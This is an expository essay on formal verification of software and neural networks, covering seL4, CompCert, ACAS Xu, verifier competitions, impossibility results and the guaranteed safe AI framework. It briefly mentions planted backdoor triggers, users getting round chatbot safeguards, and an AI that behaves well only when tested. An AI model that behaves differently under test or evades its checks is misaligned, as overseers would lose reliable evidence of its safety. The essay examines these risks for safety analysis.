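McCarthy said the goal of verification was to eliminate the need to test programs case by case. Klein told Paulson that his team still tests seL4, both the code assumed correct in the proof and the versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover. They also test verified code to measure its speed and to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they intended. The tests check the team's assumptions about the kernel, which Smith thought only experience could do.

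### What testers and attackers found

The clearest comparison between verified and ordinary software comes from CompCert, a C compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original proof at about 42,000 lines and three person-years. CompCert's main theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported tests of CompCert and ten other compilers. They used a tool to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had produced wrong code without warning.

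CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that its proof did not cover, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the compiler. The researchers then tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong-code bugs. In the other compilers, they had found many bugs in the stages that rearrange code to make it faster, but they found none in CompCert's verified versions of those stages. This is the evidence De Millo and colleagues had asked for, because the researchers had no stake in the proof and tested every compiler the same way.

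They also found a flaw in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. It omitted that a certain instruction has only 16 bits for a signed number, which must therefore be between −32,768 and 32,767. For a program that needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The proof was valid, since the instruction made sense on the processor as described. The assembler, an unverified program that turns the instructions into binary, rejected it, so nobody got a wrong program. The description was accurate only for numbers within the limit, much like Paulson's car and its 26 leaves.

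In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers, but none in the verified protocols that govern how the computers agree. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, the proof for a system called Chapar assumed that no message arrives twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that can duplicate messages. Other bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could report success when a proof had failed.

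A DARPA programme also tested seL4 by giving professional attackers full control of one section of the software on an unmanned helicopter. They could crash that section but could not get past seL4 to the rest of the system.

The most serious surprise came from the processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need and runs them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A hostile program can work out what the data were by timing its own reads. A leak like this, through something other than a program's official output, is called a side channel. In January 2018, researchers revealed two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most of the world's computers. seL4's proofs gave no protection because they left out timing, and its developers had to add a defence against Meltdown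 to the version for Intel processors. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, and his colleagues have since argued that no kernel can close all such channels unless manufacturers provide ways to reset everything that programs share inside the chip.

Even a processor, which people had designed down to the last transistor, did things that its official description left out. Hardware engineers had known about timing leaks for years, and the seL4 team had named timing as a gap, but hardly anyone had realised how much information an attacker could extract through such leaks.

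### Why verification outlasted logicist AI

Verification survived partly because its practitioners could choose what to verify and change it when a proof became too hard. The seL4 team avoided features of C that are difficult to reason about, such as pointers to local variables. They let the kernel handle interrupts only at chosen moments and at first supported only one processor core. McCarthy's traveller and MYCIN's doctors could not change the airport or the patient to make the reasoning easier.

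The domain was also nearly closed, because a processor has a fixed list of instructions, as the frame rule requires. People can easily test a description of these instructions against a real chip millions of times. Nobody could test Cyc's millions of statements about everyday life that way.

Written assumptions also helped when Spectre appeared, because people could see which assumption had failed and that the rest of the proof still held. By contrast, nobody had written down MYCIN's assumption that the cholera patient would survive the treatment. The seL4 team could still have missed an assumption, since people write such lists from what they already know. But the proof assistant helped them find many assumptions by rejecting any step whose premises were missing.

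Partial success was also useful, because a verified kernel protects a helicopter even if nobody ever verifies another program, whereas Cyc's original goal required knowledge of nearly everything. Researchers could therefore choose favourable cases. They verified kernels, compilers and protocols because these have short specifications and interact little with the outside world, so their successes are little evidence of how well anyone could specify the behaviour of a hospital. If the computers at Thule had run a verified kernel, it would have protected the radar program's memory from other programs, but the radar program would still have mistaken the moon for missiles.

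## Verifying a trained neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

The seL4 team could leave out features that were hard to reason about, but the developers of a neural network have much less control over its inner workings. They adjust its parameters, the numbers it calculates with, until it gives good answers on examples, and the final numbers mean little to a reader. Those numbers are still exact, and they determine the network's output for every input. A verifier can therefore work directly from them, as the seL4 proof worked from the binary, without guessing at a model of the network. The hard parts are completing a large search and stating what the network should do.

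### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory, the developers trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of a prototype of these networks.

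Each network takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The advice also depends on the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and on the previous advice. The developers trained a separate network for each of 45 combinations of these two values. Each network outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

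The network has 300 neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 parameters. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, sums the results, and adds a constant. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. To state it formally, let D be the set of inputs whose distance, angles and speeds fall within ranges that the engineers have chosen to represent "directly ahead". Write COC for "clear of conflict", WL for weak left, SR for strong right and so on, and y for a score. The property is:

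for every x in D, min(y_WL(x), y_WR(x), y_SL(x), y_SR(x)) < y_COC(x)

Every term in this property is a number that the network receives or computes, so whether the property holds is a purely mathematical question, like McCarthy's rule about clearing the runway. Proving that the aircraft never collide would also require a model of how aircraft move when they follow the advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

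### Splitting neurons into cases

Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but D contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an input in D for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Without the ReLUs this would be easy, because the network would be a set of linear equations, which the simplex method solves quickly. A ReLU is active and outputs its input z if z is at least 0, and it is inactive and outputs 0 if z is at most 0. Each case is linear, so once we fix the case for every neuron, the whole network is linear.

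Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of two neurons that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose we want to know whether y can exceed 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

- If only the first neuron is active, y = x, which is at most 1.
- If only the second is active, y = −x, which is also at most 1.
- If both are active, x must be 0, so y = 0.
- If neither is active, x must again be 0, and y = 0.

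y cannot exceed 1 in any case, so the property holds. Cases are easy to overlook even in a network with two neurons. The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input, which is true for the inputs between 0 and 1 used in the example, but an input of −1 gives an output of 1.

With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program avoids nearly all of them. It first ignores the link between each neuron's input and output, solves the remaining linear equations, and then repairs the neurons whose inputs and outputs do not match. It splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates limits on each neuron's input. If the input cannot be negative, the neuron must be active and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough for these limits to settle the rest.

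Reluplex proved one version of the "directly ahead" property for all 42 networks that the researchers checked, in just under eight hours of computing. It also found that 35 of 36 networks violated another property, which required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later judged this acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. In another counterexample, a network's output differed from the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex could find these counterexamples, but the researchers had to decide that the specification was too strict in the first case and that the network was wrong in the second.

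The trusted base also includes the computer's arithmetic. Reluplex rounds its numbers because exact fractions would be much slower. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a sound result.

### Bounds that are sound but loose

Newer verifiers rely more heavily on bounds. The simplest kind is an interval, which a verifier passes through the network one operation at a time. For example, if f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and x is between 0 and 1, each term lies in [0, 1]. The difference between two numbers in that interval can be as small as 0 − 1 = −1 or as large as 1 − 0 = 1, so the calculation gives [−1, 1].

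In fact f(x) is always 0. The interval is a sound over-approximation of the function because it contains every value the function can take, so any bound we prove with it is true. It is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as unrelated numbers. We can use it to prove that f(x) never exceeds 2, but it leaves open whether f(x) can exceed 0.5.

One way to tighten the bound is to track how each value depends on x. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so the difference is x − x = 0. Verifiers generalise this by bounding each neuron's value between two linear functions of the input. Another way is to split the range of x. For x in [0, 0.5] each term lies in [0, 0.5], and for x in [0.5, 1] each lies in [0.5, 1]. In both halves the difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which proves that f(x) never exceeds 0.5. The best current verifiers use graphics processors to calculate linear bounds and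 split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### The annual competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a competition every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The increase in the count does not measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

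ACAS Xu has become an easy problem. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of its instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance, though some had originally taken days. A deliberately simple tool that uses bounds without splitting proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, settled 3,108 instances in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

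The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice fits the encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
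| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives a camera movement of, for example, 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

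Nearly a third of the instances concern the tiny sentence classifiers, which inflate the overall rate from 91% to 94%. All 36 results for traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any of those networks robust.

The verifiers are also software and have bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for the competition's winner. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect or unsupported. They can usually catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, and the people who set the transformer problems had removed most instances with known counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself.

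The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, over 1,200 times as many, and companies now rarely publish the size of their leading models. The type of network also matters. The winner settled every instance for VGG-16 but only 62% for transformers less than a thousandth its size. Language models are transformers too, and the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

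The properties are even further from what people want to know about a frontier model. Nearly all of them concern how a few outputs behave when the inputs stay within narrow numerical ranges. If we proved that a chatbot's answer stays the same when the numbers representing the question change slightly, we would still know very little about whether the answer is dangerous.

### No formula for a pedestrian

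Suppose a car must brake for pedestrians, and a neural network finds them in the camera image. A specification for the network would begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian". To complete it, engineers would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how. If they defined one as two legs below a torso, they would miss people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a parked van, and they would still have to define a leg in terms of pixels.

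The logicists had the same difficulty with everyday concepts, but they could start from a higher level. Cyc's developers could use "person" as a symbol and write axioms about it. Here the engineers must get to the symbol from the 1.8 million brightness values in a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. People train networks for this task because they can't write the rule. If they could define a pedestrian over pixels in a form a computer could evaluate, they could run that definition instead of training a network.

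Robustness verification gets around this by relying on a person to label each image. Someone labels a photograph "pedestrian", and a verifier proves that the network gives the same label to every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 1/255. But if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by much more than that, so the proof does not cover the new image.

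Some of the competition's problems use other networks to define the concept. In one, a network generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. This can be proved even if the generated images look nothing like a vehicle.

One of the sentence classifiers is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The researchers reworded each question in many ways, partly with a language model. They used another network to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Nobody has proved that a new user's wording will fall inside the box, and the proof does not cover the network that produces the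 30 numbers.

Engineers can avoid the word "pedestrian" by specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring that it always stay two metres from any object. They then need a model of how objects move and of what the camera shows when an object is there, so the concept returns as part of the world model. Verifying such a car involves five broad challenges:

- **The surroundings.** Nobody knows in advance how many road users there will be or what they will do. An over-approximation that lets them do anything would fail every car, so engineers have to add probabilities, some of which they must learn from data about human drivers.
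- **The specification.** Often the only statement of what a network should do is a set of labelled examples, which covers finitely many inputs and may be biased. Many goals, such as comfort and speed, are also matters of degree that engineers must trade off.
- **The learned component.** It may have millions of parameters, and if it keeps learning on the road, the proof describes a network that no longer exists.
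- **The search.** Verifiers have to handle all of this at once, and it is hard to divide the problem into smaller ones without a specification for each part.
- **The design method.** Engineers would like to build such systems so that they are correct from the start, but methods for doing this are still immature.

A program can partly address the first challenge by working out the assumptions about the road under which the car would be safe, then checking whether those assumptions hold while the car drives. Researchers have shown this only in simple cases.

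### What the impossibility results rule out

Several mathematical results seem to show that nobody can verify AI, even in principle. The oldest, Rice's theorem (1953), concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program ever prints the word "launch". Take a program P that prints nothing. We can write a new program that runs P and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word exactly when P halts, so we could use the algorithm to find out whether P halts. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

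The theorem is about a single algorithm that must handle all programs, so it does not prevent people from proving something about a particular one. It doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu networks at all. They have no loops, so they always finish, and splitting every neuron into cases would eventually settle any property of the kind described above. (An AI agent that runs a network repeatedly, with unlimited memory, could behave like an arbitrary program.)

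Verifying these networks can still be slow. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logical puzzle of a standard kind into a network. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, as with the logicists' deductions, but an engineer may never face that case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

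Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, announces a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. As before, one can reply that a system can be built to be easy to verify. Young also argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. That reply does not answer this second argument, which concerns the specification and not the system. Young responds to the problem by developing physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

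*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a more recent result, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. The string x records an input, the AI's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of x. The theorem is that, for any formal theory that proves only true statements, there is a value of n above which the theory cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x.

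Suppose the theory proved this for some string x, with n equal to one million. A short program could go through the theory's proofs one by one until it found such a statement, then print the string. The program might need 10,000 bits for the theory and the search, and about 20 more for the number one million. So a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

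Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity does not follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the unprovable part is K(x) > n, the statement that an input x has complexity greater than n, and a safety engineer has no reason to prove that. If a policy requires a delivery robot's commanded speed to stay below 10 km/h, a verifier can confirm that a command of 8 km/h complies, however random the accompanying camera image. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, but a fixed program could check those proofs too.

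Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no safe and trusted AI system can be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

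The simplest version of the proof uses a program G that runs the AI on the question of whether G always halts. If the AI answers yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G halts at once. A safe AI cannot answer yes, because that would make its answer false. So G always halts, and anyone who assumes that the AI is safe can prove this by the same argument. The AI can never answer yes, so it is not an AGI in this sense.

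The result is correct, but the AI loses little ability by being safe. It has to answer "don't know" about a program built around its own answers, and a different AI could handle that program. Panigrahy and Sharan note that the result may not hold under looser definitions of the three terms. An engineer who wants a proof about an aircraft controller does not need a system that can answer every question a human can.

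Results like Rice's theorem apply only to a verifier that must decide about any system it receives. Developers can instead build systems to be provable, as the seL4 team did, and a verifier can reject everything it cannot prove safe. For example, a programmer doesn't need a general method for deciding whether loops halt to ensure that one loop does, because they can give it a counter that goes down by one each time and stop it at zero.

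This approach is possible for neural networks, but it makes them less accurate. Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, and Ladner and colleagues include figures for some of the best image classifiers of this kind. On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, one of them labels 84% correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier can prove that the label is right and stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. When developers train for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fall to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of the same pictures correctly, but without such a proof. No theorem requires a loss this large, and better training methods may reduce it.

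Developers have not trained today's leading language models to be verifiable in this way, so the reply does not yet cover them. Developers could instead put a smaller component between the model and the world, such as a program that blocks any command above a speed limit, and verify only that component. The proof would hold whatever the model does, but only for properties that the component can enforce.

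## The guaranteed safe AI framework

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for obtaining guarantees about the consequences of an AI system's actions. Proving that a robot will never injure anyone, for example, requires a world model, because injury depends on what happens after the robot receives a command. A proof that a program blocks any command above a speed limit doesn't need one, since the limit applies to the command itself.

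Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which people obtain from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets three conditions:

- The specification expresses which risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.
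- The world model covers all potential future effects that bear on the specification, and over-approximates them where feasible.

An appendix states this formally. A policy π gives the probability of each action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model pair. For a robot, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability of injury under any of the distributions in m. The verifier calculates a range for ψ(π, m), and the system passes if that range falls within set limits, such as 0 to one in a million.

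Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon published in 1961, was arguably the first system with separate parts for the framework's three jobs.

### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible methods for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives their levels for the world model, with examples for a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse.

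| Level | World model | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | The robot has only practised deliveries |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network generates video of what happens next |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models from science | The system proposes rules about how forklifts move |
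| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have checked every rule about forklifts |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The braking distance follows from mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The robot never issues a command above 10 km/h |

Level 5 is the strongest, but it only works for properties that do not depend on the world, like the speed limit. Level 4 has gaps too. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Developers can mix levels, for example by using a stronger model for the robot's sensors than for the people around it.

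Specifications have eight levels:

- **Level 0:** there is no specification.
- **Level 1:** human judges rely on their intuitions.
- **Level 2:** an AI that nobody can inspect interprets a rule in ordinary language.
- **Level 3:** people write a formal rule for a limited property, such as "never move within half a metre of a person".
- **Level 4:** the rule is in logic, but neural networks recognise concepts such as "person".
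- **Level 5:** an AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit each one.
- **Level 6:** people write a comprehensive formal specification by hand.
- **Level 7:** the specification encodes everything that humans might want in every context.

A robot following a Level 3 rule about people still has to detect them, so in practice it would need a Level 4 component or a sensor that reacts to any object. Level 7 requires more than Cyc did.

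The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 offers no guarantee, Level 1 uses improvised tests, and Level 2 uses standardised ones. Level 3 adds randomly generated scenarios. At Levels 4 and 5, a program keeps altering the inputs to provoke a failure. The Level 4 program doesn't look inside the system, while the Level 5 program uses the system's internal states. Verifiers at Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever. A Level 8 verifier also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound, possibly 0, on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

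Dalrymple and colleagues accept only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. They think Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. The seL4 proof is at this level. But a high level for one part does not make up for a low level for another. A Level 9 proof about a robot in a Level 1 simulator is reliable only about what happens in the simulator.

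*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that formal verification can provide a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

### Why testing is not enough

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, developers relied mainly on testing, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Testing can reveal faults, but passing every test does not show that a system has none. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone who trains a model can also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

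Testing also takes longer when the acceptable risk is small. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure. Being 95% confident would require about three million miles without a failure. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. An advanced AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during tests.

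Most of these objections apply to world models as well, since observation is the only way to find out whether a model fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about reality, and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing the model also has practical advantages over testing the AI. An AI might behave differently when it is being tested, unlike the friction of a warehouse floor. And one set of friction measurements serves every robot in the building, while each new AI needs new tests.

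### A proof before deployment and a check on every action

Suppose the warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. It drives at up to 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. From full speed, it travels 0.5 metres while reacting and 0.5 metres while braking, and it stops after 1.5 seconds. The engineers assume people in the warehouse move no faster than 2 metres per second, so a person can cover at most 3 metres in that time. If nobody is within 4 metres, the robot can always stop before anyone reaches it.

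A neural network chooses where to drive, and a small program checks each action before the robot carries it out:

1. The network proposes an action for the next tenth of a second.
2. The checker works out whether the robot could still stop in time after that action, wherever the people nearby may have gone.
3. If it could, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it brakes.

The engineers can prove this is safe before the robot drives. The robot starts at rest. Every permitted action leaves it able to stop in time, and if the checker rejects the next action, the robot brakes and stops in time. So it is never moving when it touches someone, whatever actions the network outputs. The proof certificate is this argument written in a formal language, and anyone can run it through a proof checker. During a delivery, the robot's own checker only has to do a little arithmetic.

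The proof depends on the assumptions about people, sensors and brakes, so Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. In the warehouse, a monitor could measure how quickly the robot slows down each time it brakes. If a wet floor makes the robot slow down less quickly than expected, a backup controller takes over and limits it to a very low speed. The backup has to suit the situation, since switching off a car's controller on a motorway could cause a crash. For autonomous cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a backup that guarantees less but makes fewer assumptions about the road.

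They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it stops unless it passes verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify because less can happen in it.

A monitor must detect the problem early enough to help. If the robot discovers the wet floor only while braking for a person, the backup comes too late. The engineers could have the robot test its brakes in an empty area at the start of each shift, but a pipe might burst later and wet the floor.

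### Allowing for what nobody can predict

The warehouse model allows a worker to take any path at up to 2 metres per second, including many that no worker would take, instead of predicting where the worker will walk. This makes it an over-approximation. More precisely, suppose we match each real situation with a description in the model. The model over-approximates reality if, whenever one real situation can lead to another, the model allows a step from the first description to the second. Every real sequence of events then has a counterpart in the model. If every real accident also matches a description of an accident, and no sequence in the model ends in one, then no real sequence ends in an accident.

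A nondeterministic model allows a set of behaviours without giving them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for modelling people because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. It also avoids a difficulty that the logicists had with Reiter's axioms, which needed a complete list of the causes that can change a fact. A nondeterministic model can allow for a worker turning around without listing the reasons why.

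This caution makes the robot less useful. If the engineers also want to cover people who sprint at 8 metres per second, a person can travel 12 metres while the robot stops, so the robot needs 13 clear metres. In a busy warehouse, it would hardly ever move. The engineers will probably assume a lower speed for people, so the proof will not cover someone sprinting.

Nondeterminism is also too cautious for events that are always possible but rare. Brakes can fail at any time, and if the model allows this without a probability, no moving robot can be verified as safe. The engineers then need probabilities, which they may know only roughly. The framework therefore lets a world model return a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose the robot has to brake for a person between 2 and 20 times a day, and its brakes fail between once in 100,000 uses and once in 10,000. With the worst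 values, the probability of a failure on a given day is at most 20/10,000, or 1 in 500. A single best guess of 5 uses a day and one failure in 50,000 would have given 1 in 10,000.

Sets of distributions deal well with a known event whose probability is unknown. They help much less with an event that nobody thought of, because it appears in none of the distributions. A broad description can sometimes cover such an event. "An object enters the aisle" covers a dog or a falling shelf, even if the engineers considered neither, but not a patch of oil under the robot's wheels.

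The model needs to cover only what is relevant to the specification, but somebody has to judge what is relevant. The robot's battery has little to do with collisions, but it becomes relevant if the specification forbids every injury, because it could catch fire.

### When the truth lies outside every model

We can estimate how much a proof is worth if the models themselves may be wrong. Suppose that in every model the engineers consider, the probability of harm is at most ε. Let δ be the probability that none of these models describes the real world. Harm is certain at worst when the models are wrong, so:

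total risk ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 ≤ ε + δ

| ε, the risk within the models | δ, the chance that all the models are wrong | ε + δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

In the first row, the proof contributes almost nothing to the bound. Making it a thousand times stronger, as in the second row, lowers the bound by about one part in ten thousand. The last row has a much weaker proof than the first but a better set of models, and its bound is about five times lower. The engineers should therefore work on the models until δ is about as small as ε.

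The bound is pessimistic because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If wrong models lead to harm in only 1 in 1,000 cases, the total risk in the first row falls to about 11 in a million. Monitors and backups reduce risk in this way, which is a strong reason to include them. But the 1 in 1,000 figure needs evidence that the proof cannot provide.

Estimating δ is hard. One could look at how often the assumptions of earlier proofs have failed, but there are few such proofs and they mostly concern software. Engineers can reduce δ by adding models or allowing more behaviours in each one, but this tends to raise ε because the worst model sets the limit.

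Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately, which later critics have pressed much further. They reply that the verifier can take uncertainty about the model into account, and that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second reply does not show that a model can be accurate enough for a proof of safety. Such a proof needs a model that covers every path to harm, but an AI could cause a disaster with a model that is accurate along only one.

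### Who would build the world model

People could write the world model themselves. Engineers already do this for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues think this is the best way to understand a model's assumptions. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) goes further and argues that a trustworthy world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software, not neural networks. He compares a neural network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program gets 120 answers right, we still have no reason to trust the next one. We trust a calculator because we understand its method and can prove that it works for any two numbers.

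Katz and colleagues proved general properties of the ACAS Xu networks, so Worden overstates the case when he says that nobody can do this for any neural network. He is right so far about networks the size of a language model. His example of good engineering is a steam locomotive, which stays on its rails except in very rare circumstances, so its designers need not consider streets, fields or beaches. A narrow robot can benefit from a similar simplification, but a chatbot's effects are not confined to a few known places. Worden also requires the world model to cover people's social and mental lives, because an AI's unintended effects often occur there. Writing down what matters in social life would be a task on the scale of Cyc, even if language models drafted the rules.

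An agent could also learn the model in a form that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent learn a simplified description of its surroundings, together with a certificate that bounds the error in the description's predictions. In one example, a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a faster route. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and the model does not account for the forklifts that use it. The verifier should treat the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

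If the robot enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a short program in a formal language. A model checker, software that explores everything such a program allows, would test the program against the specification and return counterexamples for the language model to use in revising it. The checker can find conflicts between the program and the specification, but only observation can reveal that the program misdescribes the warehouse. In Delgrange's scheme, the language model may also revise the specification, for instance when someone blocks a corridor. The developers would have to make sure that the language model can change the route but not the rule against collisions.

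Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. He notes that current estimates of a model's error often assume that the agent has already explored its whole environment or that the data it encounters will not change, but neither assumption holds for a robot in an unfamiliar corridor.

Instead of choosing a single model, Bayesian methods start with many theories, give each a prior probability, and update these probabilities as data arrive. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory is true. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, the true risk cannot be higher, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member with the correct theory.

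Among thousands of theories, at least one would always predict disaster, so Bengio and colleagues exclude the least plausible ones. They go through the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of all the theories up to and including it. The estimated risk is the highest given by any remaining theory. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the risk of an action at 0.1%, 1% and 50% respectively. If α is 0.05, only the first two stay, and the estimated risk is 1%. If α is 0.005, the third stays too, and the estimate rises to 50%.

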